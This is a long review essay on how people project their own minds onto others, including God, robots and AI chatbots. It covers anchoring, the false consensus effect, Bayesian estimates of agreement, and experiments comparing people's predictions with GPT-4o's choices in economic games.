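When students were not hurried, their estimates fell at the edge of the range nearest their own reading. This is what we would expect if people stopped at the first plausible figure. If they simply blended their own view with what they knew about the reader, the estimates should have fallen near the middle. Hurrying pushed the estimates past the edge but did not change the ranges. This is good evidence for the stopping rule, but it is not decisive, because the ranges and the estimates came from different students and the groups were small.

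The two ranges overlap almost completely. If the students had moved a little further into the range they considered plausible, most of the bias would have disappeared without their learning anything new about the reader.

Insufficient adjustment can also make people think worse of each other. People who adjust for another person's situation tend to assume they have adjusted enough. When that person still doesn't behave as they expect, they attribute the remaining difference to the person's character. Epley and colleagues suggest that this is how sellers come to see buyers as greedy and teachers come to see students as lazy. Ines might similarly allow twenty minutes for the robot's briskness and, when the mug disappears even sooner, decide that the robot is impatient.

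Leaf Van Boven, who worked on these experiments, has said that people predicting how someone will feel first estimate how they themselves would feel in that situation, then adjust for how the other person differs from them. This starting point is therefore also a guess. A person who is calm and well fed may misjudge how she would behave if she were frightened or hungry, and knowing more about the other person will not correct that error.

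### Similarity and the choice of anchor

People don't use themselves as the starting point for everyone. Epley and colleagues give the example of loggers and environmentalists, who probably don't begin with their own opinions when guessing at each other's. Ames (2004), in *Inside the Mind-Reader's Toolkit*, proposed that a general first impression of similarity determines whether we project onto someone or use a stereotype. In three studies that varied how similar the target seemed, people projected more and stereotyped less when they thought the target was like them.

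Reaction times give some support to the idea that people start from themselves and adjust in steps. If they do, they should answer more slowly when their answer for another person is further from their own. In three studies, Tamir and Mitchell (2013), in *Anchoring and adjustment during social inferences*, had people judge the attitudes of a similar or a dissimilar person and also report their own. People took longer on items where the two answers were further apart, but only when the other person was similar to them. The lack of this pattern for dissimilar people suggests that participants reached those answers in some other way. It also helps to rule out the possibility that people hesitate over certain questions whoever they are thinking about.

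The idea that similarity switches projection on or off has not held up well in later studies. Ishii and Takezawa (2017), in *Strategies for the inference of mental states*, report four attempts to replicate Ames's work, all of which contradicted it. Participants projected consistently, however similar the target seemed. *Testing the similarity-projection hypothesis using the reaction time paradigm* extended Tamir and Mitchell's method to other tasks and targets. Two studies reproduced the original result, but in a third the link between distance and delay also appeared for dissimilar targets. The paper suggests that the link may depend on how little people know about the target, as we would also expect from the model of jumps. This explanation came after the results, so it still needs to be tested separately.

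Larger collections of evidence show that people project more onto groups they belong to (ingroups) than onto other groups (outgroups). Researchers usually measure this by asking people to rate themselves and a group on the same attributes, then checking how closely the ratings match. Robbins and Krueger (2005), in *Social Projection to Ingroups and Outgroups*, found this difference in a meta-analysis of such studies, with projection onto outgroups positive but small. Riketta (2008), in *They cooperate with us*, likewise describes projection onto ingroups but not significantly onto outgroups as a common finding.

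This doesn't contradict Ishii and Takezawa as directly as it seems to. People tend to resemble the groups they belong to, so a person's description of herself could match her description of her groups even if she didn't base either on the other. A switch is also a stronger claim than a difference in degree, since people might start from themselves in both cases and adjust further for an outgroup. Stern and West (2016), in *Ideological Differences in Anchoring and Adjustment During Social Inferences*, found something like this when they compared liberals and conservatives. Under time pressure, both assumed equal similarity to members of their own political group. Given enough time, liberals assumed less similarity than conservatives did, apparently because they kept adjusting.

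When people judge opponents, they can overestimate how much they differ. In studies of elections, voters place themselves and two opposing candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative. Researchers call it assimilation when voters further to the left also place a candidate further to the left, and contrast when they place the candidate further to the right. *In political judgment contrast is stronger than assimilation* reports that contrast has the larger effect, especially when polarisation is high. A voter who shows contrast still uses her own position to guess the candidate's, but with the sign reversed. The formula that He and colleagues wrote for predictions about AI cannot represent contrast, because it keeps ρ between 0 and 1.

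People may also start from a generic person instead of from themselves. Ames and Mason discuss this view, known as protocentrism, in *Mind Perception*, alongside social projection and models of how people switch between strategies. When the target is an unfamiliar agent, starting from a generic person leads to anthropomorphic projection instead of self-projection. Most anchoring experiments can't detect anthropomorphic projection because their targets are people, for whom an average person is a sensible model.

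### What God thinks

A woman who wrongly assumes that her neighbour shares her view of capital punishment can find out by asking, but if she makes the same assumption about God, she is unlikely to get a correction she can check. Scripture and clergy offer some guidance, but believers disagree about how to apply it to modern questions. God is therefore a useful case for studying what happens to a first guess that gets almost no feedback.

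*Believers' estimates of God's beliefs are more egocentric* (Epley et al., 2009) reports seven studies. In four of them, some using nationally representative samples, believers gave their own opinions on important social and ethical issues and estimated the opinions of God and of other people. Their own opinions consistently correlated more strongly with those they attributed to God than with those they attributed to other people.

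The correlation could also arise because believers take their opinions from their religion. To test this, the researchers changed people's opinions in two further studies. The opinions that people attributed to God shifted with their own, while those they attributed to other people did so less consistently. This is hard to explain if believers only adopt the views they attribute to God.

In the final study, the researchers scanned believers' brains while they thought about their own beliefs, God's and another person's. Activity was similar for their own beliefs and God's, and clearly different for the other person's. Thinking about God's beliefs also produced more activity in areas associated with thinking about oneself than thinking about the other person's did. This fits the other results but adds little to them, because those areas do other things as well, and an overlap in activity can't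 show that a person consulted her own opinion first and then assigned it to God. She might, for example, feel equally certain about both.

Believers also have a respectable reason to attribute their own views to God. A woman who comes to think that capital punishment is wrong, and who believes that God is never mistaken about such things, should conclude that God thinks it wrong too. She has no comparable reason to revise her opinion of what her neighbour thinks. God differs from the neighbour in authority as well as in the lack of feedback, and the studies don't separate the two, so we can't tell from them how much of the effect comes from missing evidence alone. Although this reasoning is consistent, many believers use God's views as a moral guide, and if they revise their idea of those views whenever their own change, they can't use it to discover that they are wrong.

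### Whether more information helps

*Less Is More* (Norton, Frost and Ariely, 2007) found that people assume less similarity between themselves and a stranger as they learn more about the stranger, although the paper was mainly about liking. In laboratory studies, people who learned more of a stranger's traits liked the stranger less on average, even though people expect to like someone more as they learn more about them. A growing sense of dissimilarity accounted for the drop. Data from online daters before and after they had met showed the same pattern. When people know very little about a stranger, they can fill the gaps with whatever they like, and further facts make this harder.

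Norton and colleagues also found that once people have seen one sign that a stranger is unlike them, they are more likely to interpret later information as further signs of difference. Suppose a quiet woman learns that a stranger loves parties, and then that he is "ambitious". On its own, the word might have reminded her of herself, but after she has learned about the parties, it sounds like another difference. If she counts it as fresh evidence against a resemblance, she has counted the parties twice, and she would have reached a different opinion if she had learned the two facts in the opposite order. In this way, people can go from assuming a stranger is like them to exaggerating the differences, without the evidence justifying either.

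Reis and colleagues (2011) objected, in *Familiarity Does Indeed Promote Attraction in Live Interaction*, that people don't normally get to know each other from lists of adjectives. They had pairs of same-sex strangers interact for varying amounts of time, and the more the pairs interacted, the more they liked each other. Part of the reason was that people grew more comfortable and found their partners more responsive, which can't happen when they only read a list of traits.

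The two sets of results conflict less than the titles suggest. Reis and colleagues showed that attraction can grow with contact, but people can discover that they differ and still like each other, so the trait-list finding about assumed similarity could still hold. But conversation is also a poor source of evidence about difference, because a responsive partner adapts to the person she is talking to. Someone might come away from a pleasant hour feeling that she knows her partner well, when the partner spent much of it agreeing with her.

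People seem to start with themselves even when they are judging someone they know. Most of the research on anchoring used strangers, so Wang, Simpson and Todd (2023), in *Egocentric anchoring-and-adjustment underlies social inferences about known others*, ran eight experiments about people the participants already knew. They concluded that participants still anchored on themselves and adjusted, across targets who varied in similarity and familiarity. If that is right, getting to know someone mainly gives people better reasons to keep adjusting, which still takes effort.

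## How much one should infer from a single known kind of mind

In the experiments with Tom's messages, students who let their own reading influence their predictions were clearly wrong to do so, because they knew the listener lacked their information. Most projection is harder to call a mistake. If Ines likes the tea in her friend's flat, that is some evidence that the next guest will like it too, and she would be wrong to ignore it. We can't say that somebody projects too much until we know how much projection is justified.

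### The false consensus effect

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Forty-eight agreed. On average, those who agreed thought 62% of students would do the same, while those who refused thought only 33% would agree. Students who only imagined the request gave almost the same answers. In an example from a Data Colada blog post, people who had bought laundry detergent estimated that 69% of others had bought it, while those who hadn't bought it estimated 29%. The true figure was 42%.

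Ross and colleagues also found that students drew stronger conclusions about the character of people who had chosen differently from them. Students who refused to wear the sandwich board thought that agreeing revealed more about a person than refusing did, while those who wore it saw little difference.

The false consensus effect was called false because there is only one true percentage, so if two groups give different estimates, at least one is wrong. The psychologist Robyn Dawes objected in 1989 that people can be wrong without reasoning badly. He argued that a person's own choice is a sample of one from the population, as Krueger and Clement explain in *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (1994). Suppose two people each draw a chip from the same urn, whose contents they don't know, and one gets a blue chip and the other a red one. They should then give different estimates of the percentage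 of blue chips, although there is only one true percentage.

### Where two-thirds comes from

Dawes's argument gives an exact figure if we add an assumption about what people believe before they consult their own preferences. Suppose guests at the flat choose between tea and coffee, and let p be the share of people who choose tea. Ines starts with no idea what p is, so she treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). At this point she should think the next guest has a 1/2 chance of choosing tea.

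Then she notices that she herself wants tea. A population in which 80% want tea was four times as likely to produce a tea drinker as one in which 20% do. By Bayes' rule, each value of p therefore gains weight in proportion to p, and her posterior has the density 2p, where the 2 makes the total come to 1. The chance that the next guest also wants tea is the average of p under that density:

∫₀¹ p × 2p dp = 2/3

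A coffee drinker who reasons in the same way will put the chance of tea at 1/3. So two perfectly rational people who know only their own preferences can differ by 33 percentage points. The Stanford students who faced the real choice differed by 29 points. This kind of match led Dawes to suggest that the false consensus effect may not be false. But the students had spent months or years among other students and must have had some idea how their peers behave, so the right gap for them was probably smaller.

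With more observations, the estimate becomes (k + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of people observed and k the number who chose tea. One tea drinker out of one gives 2/3, two out of two give 3/4, and twenty out of twenty give 21/22, or about 95%. The first observation therefore moves the estimate more than any later one of the same kind.

The answer of two-thirds depends heavily on the uniform prior and is right only for someone as ignorant as the calculation assumes. *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008), a paper about a different unknown probability, points out that such a prior is not really neutral, because it puts most of its weight on moderate values and very little on extreme ones. Suppose Ines knew that 99% of people make the same choice but not which choice it is. Her own preference would then raise the chance of agreement to about 98%. If she knew that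 people split evenly, she would learn nothing from her own preference, and the chance would stay at 50%.

The economist Christoph Vanberg extended the argument to what people think others expect of them. In *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect* (2019), he imagines two tourists choosing between unfamiliar foods. If the first prefers one food, he should expect the second to prefer it too, and to predict that the first will choose it. But the inference weakens at each step. Suppose each tourist has a 70% chance of sharing the prevailing taste, and either food is equally likely to be the popular one. The first should then put the chance that they agree at 58%, and should expect the second to give, on average, only about a 51% chance to the first tourist's actual choice.

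### Too much projection and too little

Projection often helps people predict what others think. Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, had people predict the attitudes of the average married American consumer, the average fellow student at their graduate school, or their own spouse. Although they already assumed a great deal of agreement, 65% would have been more accurate if they had given their own attitudes more weight. Projecting too much was common only among those predicting consumers (63%, against 16% for fellow students and 24% for spouses). Hoch suggests that people had trouble finding other useful information about the target and applying it consistently, so they often did worse when they departed from their own view. Niimi and Watanabe (2014), in *Do we know others' visual liking?*, similarly found that people's predictions of how much others would like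 the look of cars, chairs and other objects were no more accurate than their own likings would have been.

Krueger and Clement accepted that some projection is reasonable and tried to measure the excess. In their first experiment, 122 students said whether they agreed with 40 statements, such as "I like poetry", and later estimated how many people would agree with each. They overestimated agreement more for statements they themselves agreed with (an average correlation of 0.16). Neither warning students about this bias nor showing them the true figure after every estimate reduced it, even in combination. Yet projection accounted for almost all of the students' modest accuracy, since the correlation between their estimates and the true figures was only 0.07 and fell to 0.01 when the researchers removed the influence of the students' own answers.

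In the second experiment, 97 students also learned how one other student, supposedly chosen at random, had answered. That answer was statistically as informative as their own, but their own answers shifted their final estimates by 21 points and the other student's by less than 10.

In the third experiment, Krueger and Clement returned to the sandwich board and asked 222 students to suppose that they had met one participant who had agreed to wear it, then three, then twenty, with no refusals. After twenty agreements, a student's own preference should have changed the estimate by less than 5 points. But the estimates of students who would have worn the board and those who wouldn't differed by 15 points, and the second group still thought that only 52% of students would agree. Another 97 students estimated the share of blue chips in an urn, and three-quarters of them didn't change their guess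 after drawing one blue chip. Many people seem to rely heavily on their own choice as a sample of one, even though they would ignore a single chip drawn from an urn. If so, someone who makes the right estimate from her own choice alone may be right by accident.

Economists got a different result when they paid people for accuracy. In *The False Consensus Effect Disappears* (2000), Engelmann and Strobel report that students who saw other people's choices gave their own choice too little weight. They reproduced the bias in *The False Consensus Effect* (2004). Students in groups of four each decided whether to play a lottery, then could earn €15 for correctly estimating how many of 12 others had played. When the computer showed how many in their group had played, the students again underweighted their own choice. When they had to work this out from their own winnings using simple arithmetic,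 they overweighted their own choice in every group. Engelmann and Strobel attribute the bias to a failure to process information, not to self-centredness.

That explanation doesn't fit Krueger and Clement's second and third experiments, where the students could easily see the other people's answers. But those students had no money at stake, and the twenty compliant strangers were imaginary, so the students may not have taken the information seriously. The studies suggest that people can treat themselves as one case among many when the other cases are real, obvious and worth attending to, but someone meeting an unfamiliar agent for the first time has no other cases to consider.

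### A stranger who may be of another kind

So far the stranger has come from the same population as the person making the prediction, which Ines can't assume about a robot. Let s be the probability that the robot is of her kind, in the sense that its choices follow the same distribution as those of people. If it is, the chance that it will make the same choice as her between two options is 2/3. If it isn't, and she knows nothing about its kind, the chance is 1/2. Overall:

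chance of agreement = s × 2/3 + (1 − s) × 1/2

As an illustration, if s is 0.3, the chance of agreement is 0.2 + 0.35 = 0.55. She can still infer something from her own preference, but much less than she could about another guest.

Now she asks the robot to put away the shopping, and it puts the bread in the dishwasher. Suppose an agent of her kind would make such an error with probability 0.01, and an agent of another kind with probability 0.2. The likelihood ratio is 1:20, so the odds that the robot is of her kind fall from 3:7 to 3:140. This makes s about 0.02 and the chance of agreement about 0.50, so her own preference has lost nearly all its predictive value.

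The error should also weaken every other prediction that Ines based on the robot's resemblance to people. She may have expected it to leave her letters alone, as a decent housemate would, and worried that it would sulk if she told it off. She now has less reason to believe either, though she could easily keep the first belief and drop only the second. Deciding that the robot is a *stupid* housemate would still give it a human character, because a person that confused about bread would probably also be hopeless at chess, and the robot may not be. Experiments on how people react to un-human errors test whether they revise their welcome and unwelcome predictions equally.

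The error also gives her no reason to expect the opposite of what a person would do. When there are only two options, a robot that differs from people in unknown ways may still agree with them about half the time, so the chance of agreement falls towards 1/2 rather than 1/3.

This calculation assumes that once Ines knows which kind of agent the robot is, the bread tells her nothing more about its other choices. That may well be false. If the robot has a poor camera and mistook the loaf for a dish, the error is evidence about its eyesight but almost none about its manners. She would then need a separate value of s for each way the robot might resemble people, as de Waal's grinning monkey suggests. How far s falls also depends on a guess about how unfamiliar agents behave. If they put bread in the dishwasher only one time in fifty, s would fall to about 0.18 instead of 0.02.

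### Which kind, and what lies outside it

Ines is a person, a slow drinker, a mammal and a thing that can carry a mug, and the robot belongs to the last of these groups. Philosophers call the problem of choosing among such groups the reference-class problem, and Bayes' rule doesn't solve it. The choice matters in practice, since Hoch's participants would mostly have done better to project more onto their fellow students and less onto the average consumer.

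Vanberg expects people in a group to agree because genes, culture and other shared factors give them similar inclinations. This suggests that Ines can choose by asking whether whatever produced her own choice also affects the robot. She wants the tea left alone because she is still thirsty, and the robot doesn't get thirsty. But she walks around the table because solid objects can't pass through one another, and that applies to the robot too, so here her behavior is an excellent guide to the robot's. The test depends on how well she understands why she does things.

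The value of 1/2 for agents outside her kind depends on how she lists the possibilities, even though it seems to express pure ignorance. If the robot will remove the mug either within an hour or later, she might give each a chance of 1/2. If she instead lists the first half-hour, the second half-hour and any later time, and treats them equally, the chance that the mug goes within an hour becomes 2/3, though she has learned nothing new. The value of 1/2 also assumes that human choices carry no information about other kinds of agent. If all minds have something in common, the chance of agreement should be a little above 1/2, but she can't estimate how much above from one kind alone.

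### Many people are still one example

The hundreds of people Ines knows all have the same kind of mind. If everyone she meets chooses tea, she becomes nearly certain that another person will too. But her estimate for the robot, with s at 0.3, cannot rise above 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1/2 = 0.65, and after the bread the ceiling is about 0.51. Meeting more people teaches her nothing about s or about what happens outside her kind.

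Biologists face the same difficulty when they reason about extraterrestrial life, and they call it the N = 1 problem. All known life descends from a common ancestor, so Cleland (2019), in *Challenges for a Universal Theory of Life*, counts it as a single example. In a chapter of Steven Dick's edited collection *The Impact of Discovering Life Beyond Earth* (2015), Carlos Mariscal explains that naturalists could treat each living thing as independent evidence of what life must be like as long as they believed that living things regularly arose from non-living matter. Once they accepted common descent, they had to count millions of species as one sample. Mariscal recounts Cleland's comparison with a scientist who must infer what all mammals are like from zebras alone. She might conclude that mammals have stripes and hooves, and dismiss mammary glands because only half of her zebras have them.

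Human minds also share an ancestry, so if everyone Ines knows gets bored, this may reflect something people inherited rather than something every mind must have. Meeting many people therefore does little to settle whether humans are good evidence about AI.

The debate over how easily life begins shows how hard it is to infer much from one example. Life appeared early in Earth's history, which seems to suggest that it starts readily on planets like ours. In *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, Spiegel and Turner (2011) calculated how strong this evidence is. In their more optimistic case, life could have begun once Earth was 0.5 billion years old, and had begun by 0.7 billion. If life starts readily, such an early start is almost certain. If life is extremely rare, it was equally likely to start at any point in the 3-billion-year window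 that would have left time for people to evolve by now. The chance of a start in the first 0.2 billion years is then 1 in 15, so the likelihood ratio is 15 to 1. The evidence is weaker if evolution needs much longer to produce creatures who can ask the question, because only planets where life began early can have such creatures yet. With a shorter window and a later date for the first traces of life, the ratio fell to 1.1 to 1, which is almost no evidence. Spiegel and Turner's conclusions depended mainly on the prior, and they judged that a single independent origin of life elsewhere would be far stronger evidence.

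Later work has strengthened the case that life starts quickly on Earth-like planets. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, used a newer estimate that life's common ancestor lived 4.2 billion years ago and got odds of at least 13 to 1 in favour of a rapid start. He adds that Earth-like conditions may be rare. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) tries to remove the selection effect by treating Earth before life began as a typical lifeless Earth-like planet. This assumes a particular reference class, and *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) still describes the strength of the evidence as a matter of debate.

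A similar selection effect applies to minds. Ines may be a fair sample of people, but her kind of mind is not a random sample of all possible kinds. Anyone who wonders what other minds are like must have the kind of mind that wonders about such things, whether that kind is common or rare.

Mariscal thinks biologists can still extend a generalisation about life on Earth to life elsewhere, but only if its explanation involves no accidents of Earth's history. All life on Earth uses much the same genetic code, but this is probably an accident of early evolution, so we shouldn't expect the same code elsewhere. He is more confident that life anywhere will store hereditary information in discrete units. Without them, small errors would build up with each generation, as they do in a photocopy of a photocopy. Cleland is more cautious, and argues in *Is a General Theory of Life Possible?* (2013) that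 there is positive evidence that life on Earth is unrepresentative.

Mariscal's rule applies to minds too. People like sugar because of what their ancestors ate, so their liking it is no reason to expect anything else to. But anything that fetches objects from places it can't see needs some record of where they are, whatever its history. So Ines can reasonably expect the robot to keep track of where the mugs go, but this argument gives her no reason to expect it to be bothered when she leaves one out.

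## How far people expect AI to choose as humans do

Ines can't tell how much of herself she has read into the robot until she sees what it does. Expectations about language models are easier to check, because a researcher can ask a model the same question many times and compare its answers with what people expected. In the experiment that accompanies their formula for predicted choices, He and colleagues made this comparison.

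### Nine choices and ten predictions

In January 2025, 300 people in the United States, recruited through an online platform, each made nine decisions for small amounts of money. They bet tokens on two gambles, said how large a payment in 60 days would have to be to match 150 tokens in 30 days, and divided tokens with a stranger in four versions of a giving task. They also played a prisoner's dilemma and a guessing game won by whoever picks the number closest to two-thirds of the average guess.

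The researchers then told participants that an AI chatbot had made the same decisions, plus one more, on behalf of a busy user. Participants read the chatbot's instructions and predicted its average answer to each question, earning ten cents for each prediction within 10%. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, though participants weren't told this, and it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and main measure beforehand in *Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence in Economic Decisions* (2025), so they couldn't later choose whichever measure showed the most projection.

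### What people expected of GPT-4o

In the simplest giving task, participants could give a stranger any part of 100 tokens. They gave 27.27 on average and predicted that the chatbot would give 31.68. GPT-4o gave 48.94. Its departure from the human average was therefore 21.67 tokens, of which people anticipated 4.41, or about a fifth. That fraction is r, and He and colleagues estimate it like this:

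r = |predicted − human| / (|predicted − human| + |predicted − machine|)

Each term here is an average over everybody. The result is 0 if the average prediction matches the human average, 1 if it matches what the machine does, and below 0.5 if it is closer to the human average than to the machine's. The table also includes ρ, the measure of self-projection.

| Decision | People chose | People predicted | GPT-4o chose | r | ρ |
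|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet from 100 tokens (35% chance of getting back 3 times the bet) | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Bet from 200 tokens (50% chance of getting back 2.5 times the bet) | 91.8 | 96.8 | 123.1 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Tokens in 60 days that match 150 in 30 days | 300.5 | 282.3 | 174.9 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Give from 100 tokens | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Give from 300 tokens | 80.4 | 90.4 | 142.6 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
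| Give from 100, stranger gets double | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Give from 100, stranger gets half | 27.9 | 29.7 | 38.6 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma (%) | 57.3 | 51.2 | 10.1 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Guess two-thirds of the average | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

The values of r run from 0.08 to 0.20, so people expected GPT-4o to choose much as they did. Their predictions could have been more accurate if they had asked what a well-behaved assistant ought to do. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) reports that people consider the same split most appropriate whether the money is divided by a person or by a language model acting on a person's behalf. In such games that is usually an equal split, which is almost exactly what GPT-4o chose in the simplest task. Participants predicting GPT-4o's choices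 instead expected it to fall short of this norm, as people do.

Picturing GPT-4o as a kind person would also have led to poor predictions. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 10 tokens more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. GPT-4o gave away more than people did in every giving task, but it cooperated only 10% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 57% for people. Someone who had learned how generous it was, and expected it to act like a generous person, would have predicted its cooperation less accurately than someone who knew nothing about it.

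Some of the estimates probably make people look more perceptive than they were, because the measure, r, uses distances and ignores their direction. In the first gamble, people bet 32 tokens and predicted that the chatbot would bet 36, but GPT-4o bet 12. They adjusted in the wrong direction, yet r is still 0.15. If direction counted, r would be about −0.22, which the model doesn't allow.

A similar doubt applies to the giving tasks. In September 2025, He and colleagues had 300 new people make the nine choices and predict what other participants would do. These people expected others to give 23.9 tokens out of 100, which was 3.8 more than the true average of 20.1. The earlier group's prediction for the chatbot was only 4.4 tokens above what that group gave, so most of that gap might have come from overestimating human generosity rather than from expecting the chatbot to differ from people.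 The comparison is rough, because the second group was older and less generous. In the prisoner's dilemma, people seem to have expected some difference, since they predicted a cooperation rate of 56% for humans and 51% for the chatbot.

### Predicting from one's own choices

He and colleagues estimated ρ as the slope of the line relating people's predictions to their own choices across participants. In the simplest giving task, the slope was 0.35. On that line, someone who gave nothing would predict a gift of about 22 tokens, and someone who gave half would predict about 40, although both were trying to guess the same number. In the prisoner's dilemma, where ρ was lowest, people who cooperated predicted a cooperation rate 15 percentage points higher than those who defected.

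Participants might have repeated the numbers they had entered a few minutes earlier. The extra prediction tested this because it concerned a gift from 200 tokens, a decision they had not made themselves. For each additional token participants had given out of 100, they predicted that the chatbot would give 0.85 more out of 200. Choices in the four giving tasks each accounted for 10% to 18% of the variation in these predictions, while bets on the gambles accounted for at most 4%. He and colleagues conclude that people project traits such as generosity onto the chatbot. The test rules out literal repetition, but a participant who remembered giving 30 out of 100 could still have doubled it.

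People were blending their own choice with something close to the average human choice, which is why the experiment needs two parameters. If they had been blending it with an accurate idea of GPT-4o's choice, r and ρ would add up to 1, but the sums ranged from 0.28 to 0.60.

Some self-projection is reasonable, but in the calculation about the robot and the tea, Ines's own preference counted only in proportion to s, the probability that the robot was of her kind. People should therefore project less onto a chatbot than onto other people. Yet ρ was only slightly higher in the September experiment, where participants predicted other people. The ratio of self-projection onto the chatbot to self-projection onto humans averaged 0.87 across the nine decisions, with a range of 0.63 to 1.24. If the people predicting the chatbot reasoned as in that calculation, they were nearly 90% sure that it chose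 the way people do. That much confidence isn't absurd for a system trained on human writing, but it is high for a chatbot nobody had identified.

People who used AI at least two days a week projected about as much as the rest and predicted no more accurately, and the same was true of paying subscribers. This makes sense, since drafting emails with a chatbot doesn't teach people how it would split 100 tokens with a stranger. People who spent longer than the median time on a prediction projected very slightly less, as we would expect if they start from what they would do themselves and then adjust. The 11% who copied text from the page made errors about 15% smaller, perhaps because some of them pasted the question into a chatbot.

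The experiment can't show where the expectations came from. He told Penn Today that the habit of projecting onto other people may carry over to AI, and that the marketing and design of AI products may contribute.

### Handing the decision over

He and colleagues used their model to work out what would happen if people let the chatbot choose for them, which nobody in the experiment did. Suppose Ines has to decide how much to give to a charity she knows little about. Across charities, the right amount averages £50, with a standard deviation of £10. She can give £50 regardless, investigate the charity and give the right amount, or let an AI system choose. Her loss is the square of her error, so if she always gives £50, her average loss is 10², or 100. Investigating takes time, which we can count as a loss on the same scale.

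Suppose the system always gives £19 too much. With an r of 0.5, Ines expects it to give only £9.50 too much, so she estimates her loss from delegating as 9.5², or about 90. That estimate is below 100, so she delegates whenever her loss from investigating would be more than 90. Her actual loss from delegating is 19², or 361.

If the system were worse and always gave £21 too much, Ines would expect an error of £10.50 and a loss of 110, so she would never delegate and would never lose more than 100. Reducing the error from £21 to £19 therefore leaves her worse off, because it leads her to use a system that still isn't good enough. Someone who saw the errors correctly would use neither version. With an r of 0.2, the highest value in the experiment, Ines would sometimes delegate to a system that gave £49 too much.

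Self-projection causes the same trouble even when the system chooses exactly what suits the average person. Suppose Ines prefers to give £16 more than average and has a ρ of 0.4. She expects the system to miss her preference by 0.6 × £16, or £9.60, so she sometimes delegates, although the true gap costs her 256. A friend with the same ρ who prefers to give £17 more than average expects a gap of £10.20, which is just large enough to stop her from delegating. She gives her own usual amount instead and loses no more than 100, so the person with the more unusual taste does better.

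The model has only one round, whereas real users can learn from their mistakes. But Ines would have to investigate the charity to find out that the system had given £19 too much, and that is the work she was trying to avoid.

### Expecting a machine to be different

Earlier experiments suggest that people project much less onto machines. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, investigated why people demand explanations from algorithms when judges and doctors are often just as opaque. They asked 400 people how well they understood the way a judge, or an algorithm, estimates a prisoner's risk of reoffending. On a seven-point scale, ratings averaged 5.35 for the judge and 3.96 for the algorithm. Among people who first had to explain the process in detail, the averages were 3.22 and 3.03, so the extra understanding of the judge was largely an illusion.

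To test whether the illusion of understanding came from projection, they told some of another 400 people that ordinary people find such estimates easy, and the others that ordinary people find them very difficult. This changed how well participants thought they understood how they would make the estimate themselves. It also changed their ratings for the judge (4.64 against 3.76), but not for the algorithm (3.96 against 3.99). Participants' ratings of how well they understood themselves correlated at 0.76 with their ratings for the judge and at 0.48 with their ratings for the algorithm. The second correlation may show only that some people give high ratings to everything, since changing people's view of themselves didn't change their view of the algorithm. In a third experiment, people's illusion of understanding a radiologist shrank when they thought about how they differed from the radiologist,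 but thinking about how they differed from an algorithm had no such effect.

This seems to conflict with the ratio of 0.87, but Bonezzi and colleagues asked how well people understood a process, while He and colleagues asked for a number. Someone can believe that a machine works in a way completely unlike a person and still have little basis for guessing its choices except what she would choose. The machines also differed, since a chatbot acting for a user resembles a person more than a risk-scoring program does.

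People say that AI makes decisions differently from humans. PublicPolicy.ie's *Does Interacting with AI Make Us Think More Rationally?* describes studies by Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza (2026) in which people rated decision-making on a nine-point scale from feeling to reason, giving AI 8.35 and a typical human 4.33. If the participants in He and colleagues' experiment held the same opinion, it barely affected their predictions.

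In another experiment, such an opinion did affect behaviour, and it misled people. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played the two-thirds guessing game in groups of three. They picked 29 on average against other students and 23 against two language models. Those who picked zero, the number everyone would pick if all players reasoned perfectly, said they were relying on the models' reasoning ability and, more surprisingly, on their willingness to cooperate. Both models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, picked 50.

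Participants in a study by He and colleagues predicted 49, but GPT-4o averaged 24, which fits the idea of a rational machine much better. The participants had picked 51 themselves, which suggests that few of them had worked out the game. It is hard to predict what a player who has worked it out will choose without having done so yourself.

### Reading a classifier's explanations

Research on explainable AI, which tries to make systems' decisions understandable to users, has found projection in a task with right answers. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) showed people photographs and asked which of two labels an image classifier had given each one. The classifier had mislabelled two-thirds of the photographs. Without any explanation, people correctly predicted its label 85% of the time when it was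 right but only 33% when it was wrong, so overall they did no better than chance.

Other participants saw example images and maps showing which parts of each photograph had influenced the classifier. With these explanations, they predicted more of its errors, though still only 44%, while their success at predicting its correct answers fell to 79%.

People may have expected correct labels because they would have given those labels themselves, or because they knew that image classifiers are usually right. It would have been sensible to rely on that knowledge, since the researchers had deliberately included far more failures than a user would normally meet. People expected the classifier to be right more often with categories they knew well. This is consistent with projection, but they may have thought those categories were easier for any classifier.

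*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) uses Bayes' rule to model how an explanation changes what people expect an image classifier to say. The prior is what they expect before they see the explanation, which is a map highlighting the parts of the image that influenced the classifier's answer. The likelihood depends on how closely that map resembles the one a person would draw to justify each label. Suppose someone looking at a photograph of a barn puts the odds at 4 to 1 that the classifier said "barn" rather than "flagpole". The map highlights the weathervane, which she considers eight times more likely if the answer was "flagpole". Her odds become 4 to 8, so she now expects that the classifier mistakenly said "flagpole".

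They tested the theory on 89 photographs. Without explanations, people expected the classifier to choose the correct label 73% of the time. When people saw the maps, the theory's predictions correlated at 0.86 with how often they guessed the classifier's answer for each photograph. Some of that agreement was guaranteed, because the prior came from other participants' answers to the same photographs, but the full theory predicted better than the prior alone.

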